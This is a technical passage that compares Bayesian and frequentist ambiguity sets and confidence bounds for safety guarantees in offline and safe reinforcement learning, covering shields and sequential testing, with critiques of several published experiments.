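A credible region cannot be this small. If an action has $K$ possible successors, their probabilities have $K-1$ degrees of freedom, since they sum to 1. The squared distance of the true vector from the mean, in the same units, follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. An ellipsoid of this shape contains the truth with probability $1-\alpha$ only if its radius is at least $\sqrt{\chi^2_{K-1,\,1-\alpha}}$, the square root of the chi-squared quantile. Now take a credible region of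 any other shape. If it fitted inside a smaller ellipsoid, that ellipsoid would contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$ too, which is impossible. So in at least one direction, any credible region must be wider than the smaller set by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{K-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{z_{1-\alpha}} .$$

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* adapts this theorem from Gupta's *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019). At the 95% level, the factor is about 1.5 for 3 successor states, 2.5 for 10 and 5 for 50. More data does not reduce this factor, because both sets shrink at the same rate.

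The factor is smaller at the levels planners use after dividing $\delta$ among state-action pairs. With 400 pairs, each region may leave out 0.000125 of its posterior, and the factor for 10 successors drops from 2.5 to about 1.6. The factor also depends on how many successors the prior allows. If an action can lead to only three of 10,000 states, its factor is at most 1.5 at the 95% level or higher.

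The theorem doesn't determine in which direction the excess width lies. A half-space, for example, is a credible region with no excess width for the value function that defines it, but it is extremely wide in directions that don't affect the return. Weighted norms can't make the credible region small in every direction, but they can similarly put much of its width in directions that have little effect on the return.

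### What the smaller sets give up

A credible region's guarantee also covers policies that the planner never computed. Suppose the planner runs a different policy at each of 20 sites, all based on the same posterior. If all 20 bounds come from one 95% credible region that covers every state-action pair, they hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. If each bound is computed separately with RSVF or the VaR operator at the 95% level, each holds with probability at least 95%, but the probability that all 20 hold could be much lower. To guarantee all 20 at the 95% level, the planner would also have to divide $\delta$ among the sites.

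The same applies to changes after approval. If engineers replace the action in one state, they can evaluate the new policy against the old credible region, and the original 95% guarantee still covers its bound. With the other two methods, the old bound doesn't apply to the new policy, so they need a new calculation. The weighted credible region may be worth its extra width for a system whose policy will change often.

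None of the three methods removes the pessimism from combining separate worst cases. On the route of ten actions with 50 clean trials each, every action has only two outcomes, so the plain ball already gives the exact limit for each risk. The VaR operator at $\delta/S=0.005$ therefore gives the same total of 0.99 expected unsafe outcomes. The paper's main stated limitation is that it ignores correlations between states and actions.

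An analyst can avoid this in the final claim by taking the percentile over complete models drawn from the posterior, which gives about 0.30 on the route. The sets and quantiles used in planning still matter because they determine which policy the analyst evaluates, and a planner who sees exaggerated risks may already have rejected a better one.

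## How much tighter Bayesian sets are than frequentist ones

In the published experiments, Bayesian ambiguity sets nearly always give higher guaranteed returns or better policies than frequentist sets built from the same data. The advantage ranges from slight to severalfold. But in cases simple enough to work out by hand, most of the advantage comes from the loose inequality used to build the frequentist sets, and a sharper frequentist method removes it.

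### The usual frequentist set

The standard comparator is an $L_1$ ball around the observed frequencies. For a state-action pair with $n$ observations, its radius is

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} .$$

Petrik and Russell call it the Hoeffding confidence region and credit the underlying inequality to Weissman and colleagues (2003).

The formula follows from three facts. First, the $L_1$ distance between two probability vectors is twice the largest difference between their probabilities for any group of successors. Second, by Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of a fixed group exceeds its true probability by $\psi/2$ or more with probability at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$. Third, there are $2^S$ groups and $SA$ pairs, so by the union bound the total probability of an error is at most $SA\,2^S e^{-n\psi^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for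 $\psi$ gives the radius.

The factor $2^S$ makes the radius grow roughly as the square root of the number of states. Petrik and Russell describe the growth as linear, which doesn't match their formula. With two actions, 100 observations per pair and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is 0.44 for 6 states, 0.92 for 50 and 1.72 for 200. Since two probability vectors are at most 2 apart, the set for 200 states excludes very little. With only 20 observations per pair and 200 states, the radius is 3.84, so the set contains every probability vector and the data have no effect on the worst case.

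To keep the radius fixed, the number of observations per pair has to grow in proportion to the number of states. The number of pairs grows too, so the whole dataset has to grow about quadratically, as Petrik and Russell point out.

The bound is loose for two reasons. Hoeffding's inequality must hold for any true probability, so it allows for the variance of an event with 50% probability even when the actual event is very rare. The union bound also treats $2^S$ heavily overlapping groups of states as if their errors never coincided.

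Petrik and Russell derive a smaller set that avoids most of the second problem. If the planner knows how the states rank by value, only $S$ groups of states matter, so the $2^S$ term becomes $S$. For 200 states, the radius falls from 1.72 to 0.53. Their experiments include this "monotone" set even when the ranking is unknown, so in those cases it is only a benchmark and has no guarantee.

### Guaranteed returns from the same data

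In Petrik and Russell's simplest test, one action leads to one of five successor states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew the true probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size, and computed a 95% lower bound on the expected value from each dataset. The credible ball gave higher bounds than both Hoeffding sets, and RSVF, which fits the set to the value function, gave higher bounds still. The credible and Hoeffding bounds never exceeded the true value, while RSVF's exceeded it about 5% of the time, as intended.

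A second version of the test uses an informative prior. A shop holds five units of stock, and demand is normally distributed with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. That mean is the only unknown in the transition probabilities, and the credible region did much better than the Hoeffding sets.

In RiverSwim, where the prior was a uniform Dirichlet over all states, credible sets improved "only slightly" on Hoeffding sets over 100 simulated datasets. Petrik and Russell attribute this to the uninformative prior. The frequentist sets were also helped by excluding every transition missing from the data, while the Bayesian prior allowed a move from any state to any other.

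Behzadian and colleagues gave the Bayesian methods a better prior in RiverSwim, covering only the reachable states, and found a larger gap. They simulated 20 observations for each state-action pair in five domains and compared the guaranteed returns. The table shows how far each 95% guarantee falls short of the best return in the posterior mean model, as a fraction of that return. This loss can exceed 1.

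| Domain | Plain $L_1$, Bayesian | Plain $L_1$, frequentist | Optimised $L_1$ weights, Bayesian | Optimised $L_1$ weights, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 5.83 | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Population growth | 5.24 | 5.66 | 1.84 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

The plain Bayesian and frequentist sets differ greatly only in machine replacement, where the guaranteed total cost is 42 with the Bayesian set and 115 with the frequentist one. In the other four domains, the loss is 1% to 25% lower with the Bayesian set. Optimising the weights, so that the set is narrow where its width matters most given the value function, helps the Bayesian sets more. Across the five domains, it reduces the loss of the $L_1$ sets by a geometric mean factor of 2.8 for Bayesian sets and 1.6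 for frequentist ones.

The Cart-Pole row doesn't match the returns in the paper's appendix. Those returns imply Bayesian losses of 0.66 and 0.26, instead of 0.77 and 0.12, and frequentist losses of 0.75 and 0.69. The optimised Bayesian set still has by far the lowest loss, but the gap is smaller than in the table.

A more serious problem is that Behzadian and colleagues report drawing only 20 posterior samples to set each Bayesian radius. Once the planner has divided $\delta$ among the pairs, their rule selects the largest of the 20 distances at both the 50% and the 95% level, so the two guarantees should differ only by sampling noise. Yet the plain $L_1$ guarantee is lower at 95% in every domain, falling from 33,887 to 25,252 in RiverSwim. They may have drawn more samples than they report, or they may not have divided $\delta$.

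If the Bayesian radii were the largest of 20 distances, the Bayesian sets were too small. Each would leave out about 5% of its posterior on average, and with 12 independent pairs, as in RiverSwim, the probability that all the sets contain the truth would be only 56%. The frequentist radii do include the division of $\delta$, so some of the Bayesian advantage in the table may come from sets that don't meet the stated level.

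Russel and colleagues ran a similar comparison two years earlier, with 100 observations per pair and 10,000 posterior samples. The Bayesian advantage in their results depends heavily on the choice of frequentist set. In Cart-Pole, the 95% guarantee is 23.87 with the plain $L_1$ credible ball and 3.53 with the plain $L_1$ Hoeffding ball. Switching the frequentist set to an $L_\infty$ ball, which limits the error in each successor's probability separately, raises its guarantee to 22.91. Optimising the weights raises it to 26.00, compared with 26.41 for the best Bayesian set.

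The $L_\infty$ ball does well there partly because its union bound counts $S$ successors instead of $2^S$ groups, but switching to it doesn't always help. In the inventory problem, the plain $L_\infty$ Hoeffding ball gives a lower guarantee than the plain $L_1$ ball (124 against 184), and the best Bayesian guarantee (419) is well above the best frequentist one (242). In RiverSwim, the best Bayesian guarantee is about three times the best frequentist one. All three unweighted frequentist sets give the same 95% guarantee in that domain, 490.18, which suggests that the planner returned the same fallback policy each time.

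### Whether the policies improve as well

A method may give a higher guarantee only because it bounds the same policy's return more tightly. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares the policies themselves by evaluating each method's policy in models sampled from the posterior and reporting the 5th percentile of the returns. Higher values in the table are better. The two population columns show the same problem with different numbers of posterior samples.

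| Method ($\delta=0.05$) | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR operator | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| VaR operator, normal shortcut | 67.3 | 453 | −4,006 | −4,570 |
| Credible set, plain $L_1$ | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible set, weighted $L_1$ | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Credible set, plain $L_\infty$ | 67.3 | 199 | −7,909 | −9,034 |
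| Credible set, weighted $L_\infty$ | 67.3 | 199 | −7,712 | −8,378 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding, naive | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |
| Hoeffding, optimised weights | 50.8 | 0 | −8,640 | −9,164 |

The inventory result is the most striking. The VaR and $L_1$ credible methods earn between 370 and 458, while the Hoeffding planners have a valid guarantee but earn nothing from the same records. This is presumably because the Hoeffding sets allow such low demand that ordering any stock looks like a loss.

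The other columns are less one-sided. Four of the Bayesian methods tie at 67.27 in RiverSwim, probably because they all choose the same policy, so the width of the set made no difference. The VaR operator's 68.54 has a 95% interval of ±5.08, which is too wide to separate it from the others. In the larger population problem, the plain $L_\infty$ credible set does about as well as the naive Hoeffding set, with overlapping intervals, so a Bayesian set with an unsuitable shape can evidently lose most of the benefit of using the posterior.

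The soft-robust method has the highest return in the inventory problem, and at $\delta=0.3$ it also beats the VaR operator in RiverSwim and the larger population problem. However, it gives no probabilistic guarantee.

### How much a better inequality would recover

The clean-trials example removes the complications of planning. After 50 trials without an unsafe outcome, Hoeffding's inequality gives the 95% upper limit

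$$u=0+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times50}}\approx0.173,$$

about three times the Bayesian limit of 0.057 under a uniform prior. But a frequentist analyst with two outcomes has no need for Hoeffding's inequality. The Clopper–Pearson limit comes from the binomial distribution itself. If $k$ of $n$ trials were unsafe, it is the value of $u$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\delta .$$

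If the risk were higher than $u$, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer unsafe outcomes in $n$ trials would be below $\delta$. For $k=0$ the equation reduces to $(1-u)^n=\delta$, so 50 trials with no unsafe outcomes and $\delta=0.05$ give $u=1-0.05^{1/50}\approx0.058$. Replacing the inequality with this bound therefore accounts for 99% of the reduction from 0.173 to 0.057, and the prior accounts for the other 1%.

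The two limits nearly agree even when some trials are unsafe. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta($k+1$, $n-k$) distribution, and the uniform-prior limit is the same quantile of a Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$). An analyst who wants the frequentist guarantee without a prior therefore needs one more safe trial than the Bayesian to reach the same limit. With Hoeffding's inequality, reaching 0.057 would take about 460 safe trials.

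Other frequentist bounds fall between these two or do worse. The table gives 95% upper limits for three records.

| Method | 0 unsafe in 50 | 5 unsafe in 50 | 0 unsafe in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible limit, uniform prior | 0.057 | 0.195 | 0.006 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.058 | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| Relative-entropy bound | 0.058 | 0.234 | 0.006 |
| Hoeffding | 0.173 | 0.273 | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.176 | 0.392 | 0.017 |
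| Hoeffding–Weissman $L_1$ ball, two successors | 0.209 | 0.309 | 0.066 |

The relative-entropy bound accepts every $\theta$ for which $n$ times the relative entropy between the observed frequency and $\theta$ is at most $\ln(1/\delta)$. It extends to other problems more easily than an exact calculation does, and it gives the exact limit for a clean record.

The empirical Bernstein bound replaces the worst-case variance with the sample variance $V$. In a common form, the limit is

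$$\hat\theta+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} ,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the observed frequency. With a clean record $V=0$, and only the last term remains. That term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the bound is much better than Hoeffding's at 500 trials, but at 50 trials its large constant cancels the benefit.

Behzadian and colleagues and Russel and colleagues both tried Bernstein bounds and found no real improvement over Hoeffding bounds. Their versions could hardly have helped, because the derivation assumes the largest possible variance, 1/4, and at that variance Bernstein's inequality is weaker than Hoeffding's. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about bounds that estimate the variance from the data.

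A likelihood-ratio set keeps every $\theta$ whose likelihood is at least some fraction $c$ of the maximum. For 50 clean trials, the likelihood is $(1-\theta)^{50}$, with a maximum of 1, so $c=0.05$ again gives a limit of 0.058. Analysts often choose $c$ from a chi-squared approximation, which for a one-sided 95% limit gives $c\approx0.26$ and a limit of only 0.027. If the true risk is just above 0.027, this limit is too low whenever the record is clean, which happens 26% of the time. The approximation fails here because it requires enough unsafe outcomes to estimate their frequency, and a clean record has none. Petrik and Russell also object that ambiguity sets built from likelihood levels have no finite-sample guarantee.

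### Separating the three causes

With more successors, a Bayesian set can also gain from being fitted to the value function. Petrik and Russell's five-successor test is simple enough to separate this gain from the other two. Suppose 100 observations are spread equally over successors with values 1 to 5, so the estimated value is 3. The table shows how far below 3 each method sets its 95% lower bound when it has to cover only one state-action pair.

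| Method | Margin below the estimate |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding–Weissman ball | 0.72 |
| Monotone Hoeffding ball | 0.61 |
| Credible $L_1$ ball, uniform prior | 0.51 |
| Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the mean value | 0.49 |
| Normal confidence limit for the mean value | 0.23 |
| Posterior quantile of the mean value, uniform prior | 0.23 |

The margin falls from 0.72 to 0.49 when the analyst bounds the expected value directly, which corresponds to fitting the set to the value function. It falls to 0.23 when the analyst replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation that uses the observed variance. The prior contributes less than 0.01. A frequentist can thus approximately match the best Bayesian method here, though the normal approximation isn't exact in finite samples.

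That comparison is slightly unfair to the Bayesian, because the test fixes the value function in advance. In a full MDP the planner has to compute it from the data, and a frequentist then needs a correction that the Bayesian doesn't. If the frequentist uses half the observations to choose the value function and the other half to bound it, the margin rises from 0.23 to about 0.33. This Bayesian advantage is much smaller than the difference between 0.72 and 0.23.

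The loss also depends heavily on how the set is fitted. In four of the five domains in the table from Behzadian and colleagues, the best frequentist set with optimised weights has a lower loss than the plain Bayesian ball. In machine replacement, for example, the loss is 0.94 for the frequentist set and 1.56 for the Bayesian ball. However, using the same data to choose the weights and the radius undermines the frequentist guarantee.

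Prior information can matter much more than it does in the five-successor test. The most common kind is a list of possible successors. Suppose there are 200 states and one action leads to only three of them, with equal probability. After 100 observations, the true sampling error in the $L_1$ distance is below about 0.22 in 95% of datasets, but a Hoeffding–Weissman ball that allows all 200 successors has a radius of 1.68. If only three successors are known to be possible, the same formula gives a radius of 0.32. A list of possible transitions is physical knowledge that a frequentist can use as well as a Bayesian can, so a fair experiment should give it to both.

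Russel and colleagues use a uniform prior over only the next states that appear in the dataset, which is why they call it "somewhat informative". This may be harmless for comparing returns, but it would invalidate a safety claim, because after 50 trials without an unsafe outcome, such a prior gives that outcome zero probability.

The prior can also unintentionally dominate the data. If Behzadian and colleagues' uniform prior for Cart-Pole covers all 200 cells, it has the weight of 200 observations for each state-action pair, compared with 20 real ones. The prior then contributes 91% of the posterior mean, and a narrow credible set around that mean reflects the prior more than the cart's actual dynamics.

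Parametric models, like the one for the shop's demand, are another source of information that frequentists can also use. With a known standard deviation of 1, a frequentist can estimate mean demand to within $1.96/\sqrt n$ at the 95% level, and a Bayesian with a flat prior gets the same interval. The informative prior adds more information, but the Hoeffding comparator uses neither the prior nor the normal model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the prior.

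With enough data, the prior stops mattering, provided it doesn't rule out the truth. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with the same spread as the sampling error of the estimate. This is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses in its large-sample results. A credible region and a well-calibrated confidence region of the same shape therefore end up nearly the same size. If a frequentist set stays several times wider as data accumulate, the extra width comes from the concentration inequality used to build it.

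### Exact intervals in larger models

An analyst can extend exact binomial limits to a whole MDP by giving each transition probability its own interval. There are then at most $S^2A$ errors to guard against (twice that for two-sided intervals), so the radius depends on the logarithm of the number of states.

If there are 400 state-action pairs, each with two outcomes and 50 clean trials, and $\delta=0.05$ is divided equally among the pairs, the exact frequentist limit on each risk is 0.165. The Bayesian limit is 0.162, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.300. The ratio of Hoeffding's limit to the exact one is smaller here than in the single-pair case because each pair requires much higher confidence.

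Separate intervals fit poorly when an action has many likely successors, because the worst case can set several probabilities to their limits at once. One remedy is to split a transition into a series of two-way choices. The first is whether the system moves to successor 1, the second is whether it moves to successor 2 given that it didn't move to successor 1, and so on. Each choice is a binomial experiment with an exact interval. The later choices have fewer observations, so it makes sense to put the unsafe successor first.

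If engineers can run the finished policy, they may not need transition probabilities. Statistical model checking runs the whole system repeatedly and counts how often it violates the requirement. With 50 independent runs and no violation, the Clopper–Pearson limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0.058, regardless of the number of states in the model. The method uses no union bound over state-action pairs and no rectangular worst case. The limit applies only to the policy the engineers ran, over the length of each run, and only if they fixed the policy before the runs began. They must also run a policy that might be unsafe, which the analysis was often meant to avoid.

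In safe policy improvement, the planner keeps the current policy unless the data show, with high confidence, that a new one is better, so the choice of bound directly affects which policy is deployed. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) is the source of the naive Hoeffding baseline that earned nothing in the inventory problem. With a loose set, the planner keeps the old policy long after the data could justify a change. Two-way splits and exact intervals would help here without requiring a prior.

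### Errors that these tests could not reveal

Petrik and Russell's single-state test drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used. Whatever that prior is, a correctly computed posterior quantile then fails at its nominal rate on average. If the methods and the true probabilities shared a far too optimistic prior, the failure rate would still be 5%. RSVF's 5% is therefore evidence that the algorithm computes the quantile correctly, but not that the prior suits any real system. This check of the computation is approximate, because with 200 datasets the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

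*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* has a similar limitation, because its training and test models both come from one posterior. Similar results on the two sets show that the planner didn't overfit the sampled models, but any error in the prior affects both sets. Scoring every policy by a posterior percentile also favours the Bayesian methods, which try to maximise that percentile. If a Hoeffding planner protects against models with very low posterior probability, that protection doesn't raise its score, even if one of those models is the true one.

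The comparisons of guaranteed returns have a different weakness. Behzadian and colleagues report the return each method guarantees but not how often the true return falls below it. A planner who ignored all uncertainty and reported the return in the posterior mean model would have a loss of zero on their scale, better than every method in the table. A set that is too small, because of an optimistic prior or too few posterior samples, also lowers a method's loss.

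Petrik and Russell's RiverSwim experiment comes closest to a real test of a prior. Its true model is the standard benchmark rather than a draw from the prior, and the uniform prior fits it badly because it spreads probability over moves that can't happen. The experiment produced no false claims, which is some reassurance, but it used only one true model, and the union bound and the rectangular worst case could have hidden a considerable error in the prior.

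## Bounding the chance of reaching an unsafe state while the model is still being learned

All of these comparisons use a fixed dataset. An agent that learns while it operates collects its own data, and any new observation may be the accident that the guarantee was meant to prevent. Its safety requirement usually limits the probability of an event, such as a limit of 0.1 on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. As with any chance constraint, the analyst must also choose a confidence level for the limit, here 95%.

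### Worst-case reachability with intervals

The simplest ambiguity set for this purpose gives each transition probability its own interval, which turns the MDP into an interval MDP. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use an interval MDP as the learner's working model. The intervals change as data arrive, and at any time a planner can compute a policy that is robust to every model within the current intervals.

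Let $h(s)$ be the worst-case probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ if the agent acts as safely as it can. The planner fixes $h$ at 1 in the unsafe states, starts at 0 everywhere else, and repeats the update

$$h(s)\ \leftarrow\ \min_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,h(s').$$

The inner maximum is easy to compute. The planner gives every successor its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successors first, filling each to its upper bound before moving to the next. Suppose an action can lead to an unsafe state ($h=1$), a narrow corridor ($h=0.2$) or the goal ($h=0$), with probability intervals of 0.01–0.06, 0.1–0.3 and 0.6–0.9. The lower bounds add up to 0.71. The planner adds 0.05 of the remaining 0.29 to the unsafe state, 0.2 to the corridor and 0.04 to the goal. The worst-case risk is $0.06+0.3\times0.2=0.12$, which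 is over the limit. If more data lowered the unsafe state's upper bound to 0.03, the risk would fall to 0.09 and the action would meet the limit.

Without a discount factor, the updates can converge very slowly, and they approach the answer from below. If every step has a 0.001 chance of an accident and the process never ends, the true probability of an accident is 1, but after 100 updates $h$ is only 0.095. A program that stops when $h$ changes by less than 0.002 would stop almost immediately and report a tiny risk. To support a safety claim, the planner needs a method that also approaches the answer from above.

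### Transitions missing from the model

A small error in a transition probability changes a discounted return by a limited amount, but it can change the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from zero to one. This happens in a process that never ends, where any fixed positive probability of an accident at each step eventually leads to one. If the analyst deletes a transition to an unsafe state because it hasn't appeared in the data, a robust calculation over the remaining transitions can't account for that danger.

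The bound on total risk also depends on the probability of leaving a dangerous situation safely. Suppose a robot retries a manoeuvre until it either reaches the goal, with probability $g$ per attempt, or has an accident, with probability $\theta$ per attempt. Its total risk is $\theta/(\theta+g)$, which is about 2% when $\theta=0.001$ and $g=0.05$. If the interval for $g$ includes zero, then in the worst case the robot retries until it has an accident, so the bound is 1 for any $\theta>0$.

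Suilen and colleagues therefore assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible, and require each of these to have a lower bound above zero. They start each unknown probability at the interval from $\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=0.0001$ in the experiments. This keeps the goal reachable, but the arbitrary $\varepsilon$ strongly affects the result until data raise the lower bound on $g$. With $g=0.0001$ and $\theta=0.001$, the robot's risk is 91%.

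### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield sits between a learning agent and its environment and blocks actions whose upper bound on risk exceeds a limit. With an interval MDP, the bound for action $a$ in state $s$ is the inner maximum in the update above. The agent can use any learning method with the remaining actions.

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't necessarily limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose the shield's limit is 0.1, and an action has a 1% chance of causing an accident but otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where a perfectly safe alternative is also available. The shield computes a bound of 0.01 for the risky action, because the calculation assumes that the agent will act safely afterwards, and so allows it every time. After 100 uses, the chance of an accident is 63%. To prevent this, the designer has to bound the risk of the complete policy or make the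 shield track the accumulated risk.

*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) describes a learning agent with a similar component, called a safe padding. One part of the agent learns to reach a goal. Another estimates, for each action, the probability of leaving the safe states within a few steps, and removes the action if that probability reaches or exceeds a critical value. At first the agent looks several steps ahead and may choose only the safest of the permitted actions. As it gains experience in a state, it looks fewer steps ahead and may choose among more of them.

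They tested it on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes to the intended cell 85% of the time and to a random nearby cell otherwise. To reach the target, the agent must cross a bridge between unsafe cells. They also tested it on the game Pacman, starting from a position where the ghosts are likely to catch the player.

| Test | Training episodes | Failures without the padding | Failures with it |
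|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 500 | 36.48% | 0% |
| Pacman | 20,000 | 52.69% | 10.77% |

The padding clearly helped, but these results don't support a guarantee. On the grid, the critical probability was 0.82, so the agent could take an action with an estimated 81% chance of leaving the safe area. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose this value knowing how slippery the grid was, and they recommend a conservative value when the environment is unknown. The Pacman comparison is also inconsistent. In the results table, the unprotected agent wins 47% of its first 20,000 games, but in the text it first wins after 80,000.

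The larger problem is that the agent estimates risk from observed frequencies alone, even though it stores transition counts as a Dirichlet belief. A successor it hasn't yet seen therefore has probability zero, and from the default starting counts, one safe trial gives the safe successor a probability of 1. The agent assumes that it will later take the most dangerous actions available, but it makes no similarly pessimistic allowance for error in its estimated transition probabilities. A shield based on an upper credible limit would assign a much higher risk after one safe trial than after 50.

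In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) also update Dirichlet models during exploration, and they approximate the mean and variance of the agent's belief about its policy's risk. These give a valid upper limit on the risk through Cantelli's inequality, by which a quantity with variance $v$ exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $v/(v+t^2)$. For the action with 50 clean trials and a uniform prior, the 95% limit is 0.101. This is well above the exact 0.057, but it doesn't require knowing the posterior's shape. A normal approximation with the same mean and variance gives 0.050, which is too low.

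### How many clean trials open the shield

Suppose a shield limits an action's immediate risk $\theta$ to 0.1, at the 95% level, and that no trial of the action so far has reached an unsafe state. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that $\theta$ exceeds 0.1 after $n$ such trials is $0.9^{\,n+1}$, which first drops below 0.05 at $n=28$. The exact frequentist bound requires $0.9^{\,n}\le0.05$, or 29 trials. Hoeffding's inequality requires $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}\le0.1$, or 150 trials.

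| Bound | Clean trials needed | Chance that an action with a 1% risk has a clean record that long | Same chance for a risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible limit, uniform prior | 28 | 75% | 5.2% |
| Exact binomial | 29 | 75% | 4.7% |
| Hoeffding | 150 | 22% | about 1 in 7 million |

Earlier permission lets the agent use a good action sooner, but it also allows an action just over the limit about one time in twenty. Under the stricter rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, this almost never happens. However, if the trials take place in the real system, the stricter rule isn't clearly safer, because it requires 122 more trials of the action. An action with a 1% risk causes 0.28 unsafe outcomes on average in 28 trials and 1.5 in 150. If the risk is 10%, the averages are 2.8 and 15, unless someone stops the trials early.

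These counts are for a single state-action pair. If a shield covers 400 pairs and divides the 5% equally among them, the counts rise to 85, 86 and 450 clean trials per pair.

### Where the first trials come from

Before any trials, the 95% limit under a uniform prior is 0.95, so the shield blocks the action. Because the agent then never tries it, the limit never falls and the action stays blocked. Unblocking it requires information from a source other than the agent's own trials of that action.

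A more optimistic prior is the easiest but most dangerous way to break the deadlock. With a uniform Dirichlet prior over 30 successors, one of them unsafe, the 95% limit is 0.098 before any data, so the shield would permit an untried action.

The uniform two-outcome prior has the opposite problem, because it gives a probability of 1/29, or 3.4%, of getting through 28 trials without an unsafe outcome. Engineers who held this belief would expect an unsafe outcome during testing with probability 96.6% and shouldn't run the trials in the real system. If they are willing to run them, they probably already believe that the action is fairly safe, and they should be able to defend that belief with other evidence.

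That evidence can come from a simulator, a test site where an unsafe outcome does little damage, or records of similar actions. Each source helps only to the extent that its transition probabilities carry over. Hasanbeig and colleagues compare their agent to novice helicopter pilots, who lift off slightly, land at once, and gradually lengthen the hover. Every short hover gives the pilot information while a safe landing is still possible. To learn this way, an agent needs a hierarchical or parametric prior that lets data from short hovers inform its estimates for longer ones.

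Suilen and colleagues avoid the problem of safety during learning by assuming that the learner can sample the true system freely. To explore efficiently, the learner follows the policy that would be best if every uncertain probability took its most favourable value. The final policy is robust, but because this optimistic policy collects the data, the method suits a simulator or a test site better than a machine in service.

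### Checking after every trial

A shield that recomputes its bound after every trial gives a bad action many chances to pass. For example, an action with a risk of exactly 0.1 should fail a test for risk below 0.1. If engineers run 29 trials and apply the exact 95% test once, the action passes with probability 4.7%. If they test after every trial, it can pass with no unsafe outcomes in 29 trials, at most one in 46, at most two in 61, and so on. It then has an 11.5% probability of passing at some point in the first 100 trials.

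This probability rises slowly towards 1 because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the observed frequency and the true risk eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors. A sufficiently patient developer can therefore get the action approved without falsifying any records.

Frequentists deal with this by using a confidence sequence, a series of limits $u_1,u_2,\dots$ such that, for every true risk $\theta$,

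$$\mathbb P_\theta\big[\theta\le u_n\ \text{for all }n\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The words "for all $n$" are inside the probability, so engineers may check whenever they like and stop for any reason.

A betting game gives a way to construct one. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the risk is some $q$ below 0.1. A safe outcome multiplies the money by $(1-q)/0.9$, and an unsafe one multiplies it by $q/0.1$. These odds are fair if the true risk is 0.1 and unfavourable if it is higher, so in either case Ville's inequality limits the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1/20. The shield can therefore open as soon as the gambler has 20 units, however many times it checks. Repeating the construction with every other possible risk limit in place of 0.1 gives the whole sequence.

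A gambler who bets on $q=0$ reaches 20 units after 29 clean trials, the same number as with the exact test, but loses everything at the first unsafe outcome. This corresponds to giving each action one chance. A gambler who spreads the initial unit evenly over all $q$ between 0 and 0.1 needs 43 clean trials and can recover from an unsafe outcome. The 14 additional trials make it possible to keep checking indefinitely. The guarantee holds whatever the true risk is, even though the spread over $q$ looks like a prior, so a poor choice of spread only delays permission.

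### Whether Bayesians need a correction

Many Bayesians hold that repeated checking needs no correction. If the decision to stop depends only on the recorded outcomes, its probability given those outcomes is the same for every $\theta$, so it cancels from Bayes' rule. After 28 clean trials, the posterior is the same whether the engineers planned 28 trials in advance or stopped because the limit had just fallen below 0.1. If the risks of many actions follow the prior, at most 5% of the permitted actions are above the limit under any such stopping rule.

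The critics accept this calculation but object that it averages over the prior, and that few people who use a uniform prior believe that risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a particular action with a risk of 0.1, the uniform-prior rule has a 12.4% chance of passing the action within 100 trials, slightly worse than the exact test, and like that test it passes the action eventually. This matters most when the person who wants approval also decides how long to test. A developer whose actions are mostly just over the limit could get them permitted far more often than one would expect from the 95% figure.

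A regulator who receives claims from developers therefore has good reason to ask for a confidence sequence or for a number of trials fixed in advance. An operator whose prior is based on real experience needn't discard a posterior because of when the testing stopped, but has to be careful if the reason for stopping isn't in the data. For example, if a technician ended the trials because the gearbox had started to make a strange noise, the noise is evidence about $\theta$ that the record of 28 successes doesn't include.

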